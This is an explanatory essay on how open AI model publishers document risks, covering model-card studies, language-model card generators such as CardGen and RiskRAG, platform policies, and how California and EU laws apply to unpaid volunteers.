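The first batch shows no benefit and the second shows a large one. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and it should have affected the comparison models too. Chance is at least as good an explanation. In a batch of 16, a single model whose downloads tripled would raise the average change by 12.5 percentage points.

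Even a solid increase in downloads would not show that people want to read about risks, because the new cards also explained what each model did and how to run it, which could attract users on its own. Download counts also don't show whether anyone used a model more carefully. The experiment does suggest that a fuller card probably doesn't drive many users away, which should reassure developers who worry about advertising their models' weaknesses.

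About half of all Hugging Face downloads go to 2,875 models. At the study's 40 minutes per card, one person could write cards for all of them in roughly a year, so a platform could realistically improve the documentation that most people encounter. But an outsider can only write down what is already known about a model. If nobody has tested it on questions in Spanish, the outsider can't report how well it handles them.

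### Cards written by language models

A language model can write a card in much less than 40 minutes. The pipeline CardGen, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, built for this, fills in 31 questions based on Hugging Face's guidelines. For each question, it works as follows:

1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones.
2. It looks at the section titles of the model's research paper and README and picks the sections most likely to help.
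3. It makes up a plausible answer, which CardGen uses only as a search query to find similar passages in those sections.
4. It writes the real answer from the passages found.

For the question on bias and risks, CardGen tells the language model to answer as a "practical ethicist".

Liu and colleagues then had people compare seven generated versions of each of 50 cards with a human-written one. The scores below seem to be average ranks from 1 to 8, where 8 is best, because the eight scores for each quality add up to 36, the sum of the numbers 1 to 8.

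| Quality | Human | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 | 5.24 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 6.21 | 4.99 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 | 4.51 |
| Quality of references | 6.13 | 6.75 | 5.40 | 4.28 |

CardGen's model cards were far more complete than the human-written ones, which ranked slightly higher on accuracy. The ranks don't show how many errors any card contained. Hugging Face staff produced the human versions by rewriting cards for other people's models, so the test provides little evidence of how CardGen compares with a model's own developers.

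The section on risks was harder to generate reliably than the one on test results. In an automatic check of GPT-4's output, the source passages supported about 86% of the statements in the results summary but only 64% of those on bias, risks and limitations. Newer language models probably make fewer unsupported statements, but they depend on the same papers and READMEs, which Liu and colleagues warn may overstate how good a model is. Many models on Hugging Face have no paper.

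*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) can list a new model's risks without a paper about it, by drawing on information about similar models. It uses the 2,672 model cards with original risk text found on Hugging Face, plus 649 cases from the AI Incident Database. Given a short description of the new model, the tool finds the most similar cards and incidents and has GPT-4o turn them into a list of risks, adapting them where necessary. For a model trained on Chinese text, for example, the "non-English" in "underrepresents cultures using non-English languages" becomes "non-Chinese". The tool then matches each risk to possible uses and precautions, and puts risks that have already caused harm near the top.

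The researchers tested the tool by having it predict the hidden risk sections of 215 popular cards. When it drew on ten similar cards, it found about 75% of the risks that the developers had listed, but only about 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. The researchers read the results for ten models and judged that some of the other suggestions were repeats or didn't apply, while others were real risks that the developers had left out.

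In a study of 50 developers, 74% preferred *RiskRAG*'s version to the original risk section. They rated it much higher for covering a wide range of risks and for suggesting precautions, but not significantly higher for relevance to their task. In a second study, 115 developers, designers and media workers chose between two models for a job such as subtitling broadcasts. The developers and designers gave better reasons for their choice after reading a *RiskRAG* report than after reading an ordinary card. Developers and media workers also became less confident after reading about the risks, especially with *RiskRAG*. The researchers interpret this as caution, which seems reasonable because the two models were about equally good.

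The main danger with generated text is that the model may not have the risks it describes, and neither study checked for this. Suppose the volunteers behind Leaflet, the medicines chatbot, ask a tool to draft their risk section. It might write that the model "endangers vulnerable patients by giving inaccurate dosage information". This sounds more specific than "makes mistakes", but the tool would probably write it about any medical chatbot, including one that never gets a dose wrong. The tool has no way to report that Leaflet gave an adult dose in answer to 31 of 200 questions about children.

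Generated drafts would also make the counts in studies of model cards less meaningful. Researchers can now exclude unfilled templates by searching for a few stock phrases. If every uploader used a tool to generate plausible risks, the share of cards with risk content could rise to nearly 100% without anyone testing their models. Liu and colleagues worry that heavy reliance on templates would make cards more alike and discourage developers from raising new problems.

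Projects can use these tools more safely by treating their suggestions as a list of things to test. Leaflet's volunteers could respond to a suggestion about dosage by writing their 200 questions, then replace the suggestion with the test result. Better measurements of the tools would also help. *MetaGAI* (2026), a larger set of cards for testing card generators, describes the earlier test sets as limited in scale and coverage.

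### What the platforms ask for

Hugging Face could reach more publishers by changing its upload page than any add-on could, but it has mostly relied on encouragement. Bhat and colleagues found in 2022 that the platform did not check a card's content or structure at publication, and Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it let developers decide what to report. Its course still describes cards as optional. Publishers also choose whether to gate access. GitHub suggests that projects include a README, a licence and a security policy, but does not require any of them.

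Defaults have the most effect when software can supply the answer, as training software can for environmental impact but not for risks. In Liang and colleagues' 2022 data, two automatic training tools had written 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections, and the share of model cards with such a section was rising.

The platforms are stricter about a few kinds of content. GitHub's acceptable-use policies forbid projects designed to make non-consensual intimate images with synthetic media, and Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. These rules apply to both volunteers and companies, and require no extra work from an ordinary maintainer. They concern what a project is for, so a badly documented medical model doesn't break them.

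Advice for everyone else is voluntary. In 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities, published guidance on reducing the risks of open models after a workshop with GitHub. According to GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI*, the guidance has separate advice for those who build, host, adapt and serve models. This suits open projects well, because different people often do these jobs. But volunteers have to know that the guidance exists and choose to follow it.

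### Which laws cover an unpaid publisher

Three laws matter most for open projects in December 2026, and they treat volunteers very differently.

| Law | Does it cover an unpaid individual who publishes a model? |
|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | Apparently yes, if the model makes images, video or audio |
| EU AI Act | Usually not for the model alone, but possibly for a chatbot or a high-risk system |
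| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No, unless the project is part of a commercial activity |

California's AI Transparency Act, which is meant to help people recognise AI-generated media, took effect on 2 August 2026. At first it applied only to generative systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. SB 1000, which became law and took effect on 30 September 2026, removed that threshold. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), the Act now covers any person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. It has no exception for people who work alone or without pay.

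Suppose one of Leaflet's volunteers fine-tunes an image generator to draw medicine packets and uploads it to Hugging Face. As far as is technically feasible, every picture it makes would need a hidden label with the volunteer's name, the model's name and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the model created or altered the picture. The volunteer would also have to offer a free tool that checks pictures for these labels, or link to someone else's suitable tool. Leaflet itself produces only text, so it has nothing to label unless the volunteers have it read its answers aloud.

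The label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". This is close to impossible for an open model if separate code adds the label, because users can delete that code, just as they can switch off Stable Diffusion's image checker. The words "technically feasible" may excuse the volunteer, but the law includes no guidance on how they apply to open weights. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so 30 days could cost $150,000. Only the state's Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. They may have little interest in suing hobbyists, but the law has no exemption for hobbyists.

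From 1 January 2027, the Act will also prohibit websites that offer the code or weights of generative systems from knowingly providing any system that fails to add the labels. Hugging Face and GitHub both fit the definition. They might respond by asking each uploader to declare that their model complies, but many uploaders would probably do so without understanding the declaration.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, was adopted in 2024. Under Article 2, it exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they involve prohibited practices, are high-risk, or are subject to transparency duties, such as the requirement that chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine. The Act would still apply to a volunteer-run loan fund that built its own credit-scoring model and published the code, because it lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Leaflet would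 also be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside approval.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, their providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to developers who build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts providers of open models from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use.

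The second of those duties is closest to a model-card requirement, since it is meant to help other developers understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The Act drops this duty for most of the models readers would find on Hugging Face.

Instead, a recital with no legal force of its own encourages developers of smaller open-source tools and components to adopt practices such as model cards.

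Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model rarely takes on these duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, they normally apply only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which is far more than a volunteer with one graphics card can supply.

The EU's **Cyber Resilience Act** covers the security of software and connected devices. It largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send more detail within 72 hours. Most of the law's other duties start in December 2027.

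The Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but can't be fined under the Act. An individual can't be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons.

Leaflet's volunteers would therefore have no duties unless they started to make money from it. A pharmacy that sold an app containing their code would be responsible for the app's security. If the pharmacy found a vulnerability in Leaflet's code, it would have to tell the volunteers and share any fix it had written.

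### The dispute over revoking licences

Most of the public argument about SB 1000 concerned licences rather than the user threshold. Under the earlier rules, a provider that licensed its system to others had to require them by contract to keep the labelling feature. The provider also had to revoke the licence of anyone it knew had removed the feature, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee.

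GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked for changes to the law. They argued that a publisher couldn't both obey it and use an open-source licence, because such licences are perpetual and irrevocable. They also considered the duty unnecessary, because the law already covers developers who modify and deploy a system. They preferred the approach in an EU code of practice on transparency. According to GitHub, that code only requires open-source publishers to tell later users about good documentation practices.

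The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, disagreed. In a template letter for supporters to send to legislators, it accused the companies of "purposely misunderstanding open source licensing". It said that none of them had released a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence, and that even copyleft licences already deal with conflicting laws. It cited sections from two versions of the GNU General Public License that bar people from distributing the software if they can't satisfy both the licence and their other legal obligations.

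The companies had the better argument on revocation. The sections the Conservancy cites cover what a user should do when the law forbids sharing, but they don't let a publisher withdraw the licence. Apache 2.0, which many open models use, describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. But the Conservancy was right that a state can forbid people to share a system without changing its licence.

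Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure in the final law. A provider who knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the law has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A provider who used Apache 2.0 can send the notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't comply, the provider must tell the Attorney General. Providers don't have to monitor what others do with their models.

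This solves the licensing problem with little downside for volunteers, who will rarely know who has modified their model. Removing the user threshold probably matters more to them.

### For and against duties on publishers

The main argument for legal duties is that the voluntary system hasn't worked well. In July 2024, years after Hugging Face made the model card its default document, only about 14% of cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. Publishers also know things that others can't easily find out, such as which data they used and which tests they skipped. And if everyone has to report weaknesses, publishers who disclose them no longer look worse than those who would otherwise have said nothing.

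Opponents reply that volunteers can stop offering their software instead of complying. Slater describes the same worry about another California law, which requires operating systems to record users' ages. Linux distributions often have no central accounts or paid staff, and open-source groups warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in the state. Legislators revised the law to exempt those who distribute an operating system or application under terms that let people copy, share and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

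No study seems to have measured how many volunteers leave because of such laws, but the effect is worth considering even without proof. A company can pay a lawyer to find out what "technically feasible" means, while an individual who earns nothing from a model has little reason to take even a small risk of a $5,000 fine.

Slater proposes matching duties to what people know and control. California's new licensee rule does this, because it applies only when the provider knows of a breach. The labelling rule fits less well, because it makes a hobbyist responsible for a feature that any user can remove. Slater also points out that small projects need legal and technical experts to win such changes, and few have them.

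The other objection is that a duty to document risks would produce more boilerplate. This seems likely if the law requires only a section on risks. A publisher could comply with "this model may be biased", or with a page written by a drafting tool, and a regulator would struggle to prove either false.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. A law could require publishers to list the tests they ran and the languages and groups of people covered, with "none" allowed as an answer. That would take a volunteer a few minutes and wouldn't force anyone to pay for testing. Many would answer "none", but a pharmacy choosing a chatbot could then see which models it had to test itself. A false claim about a specific test would also be easier to disprove than a vague one, because the publisher could be asked for the results.
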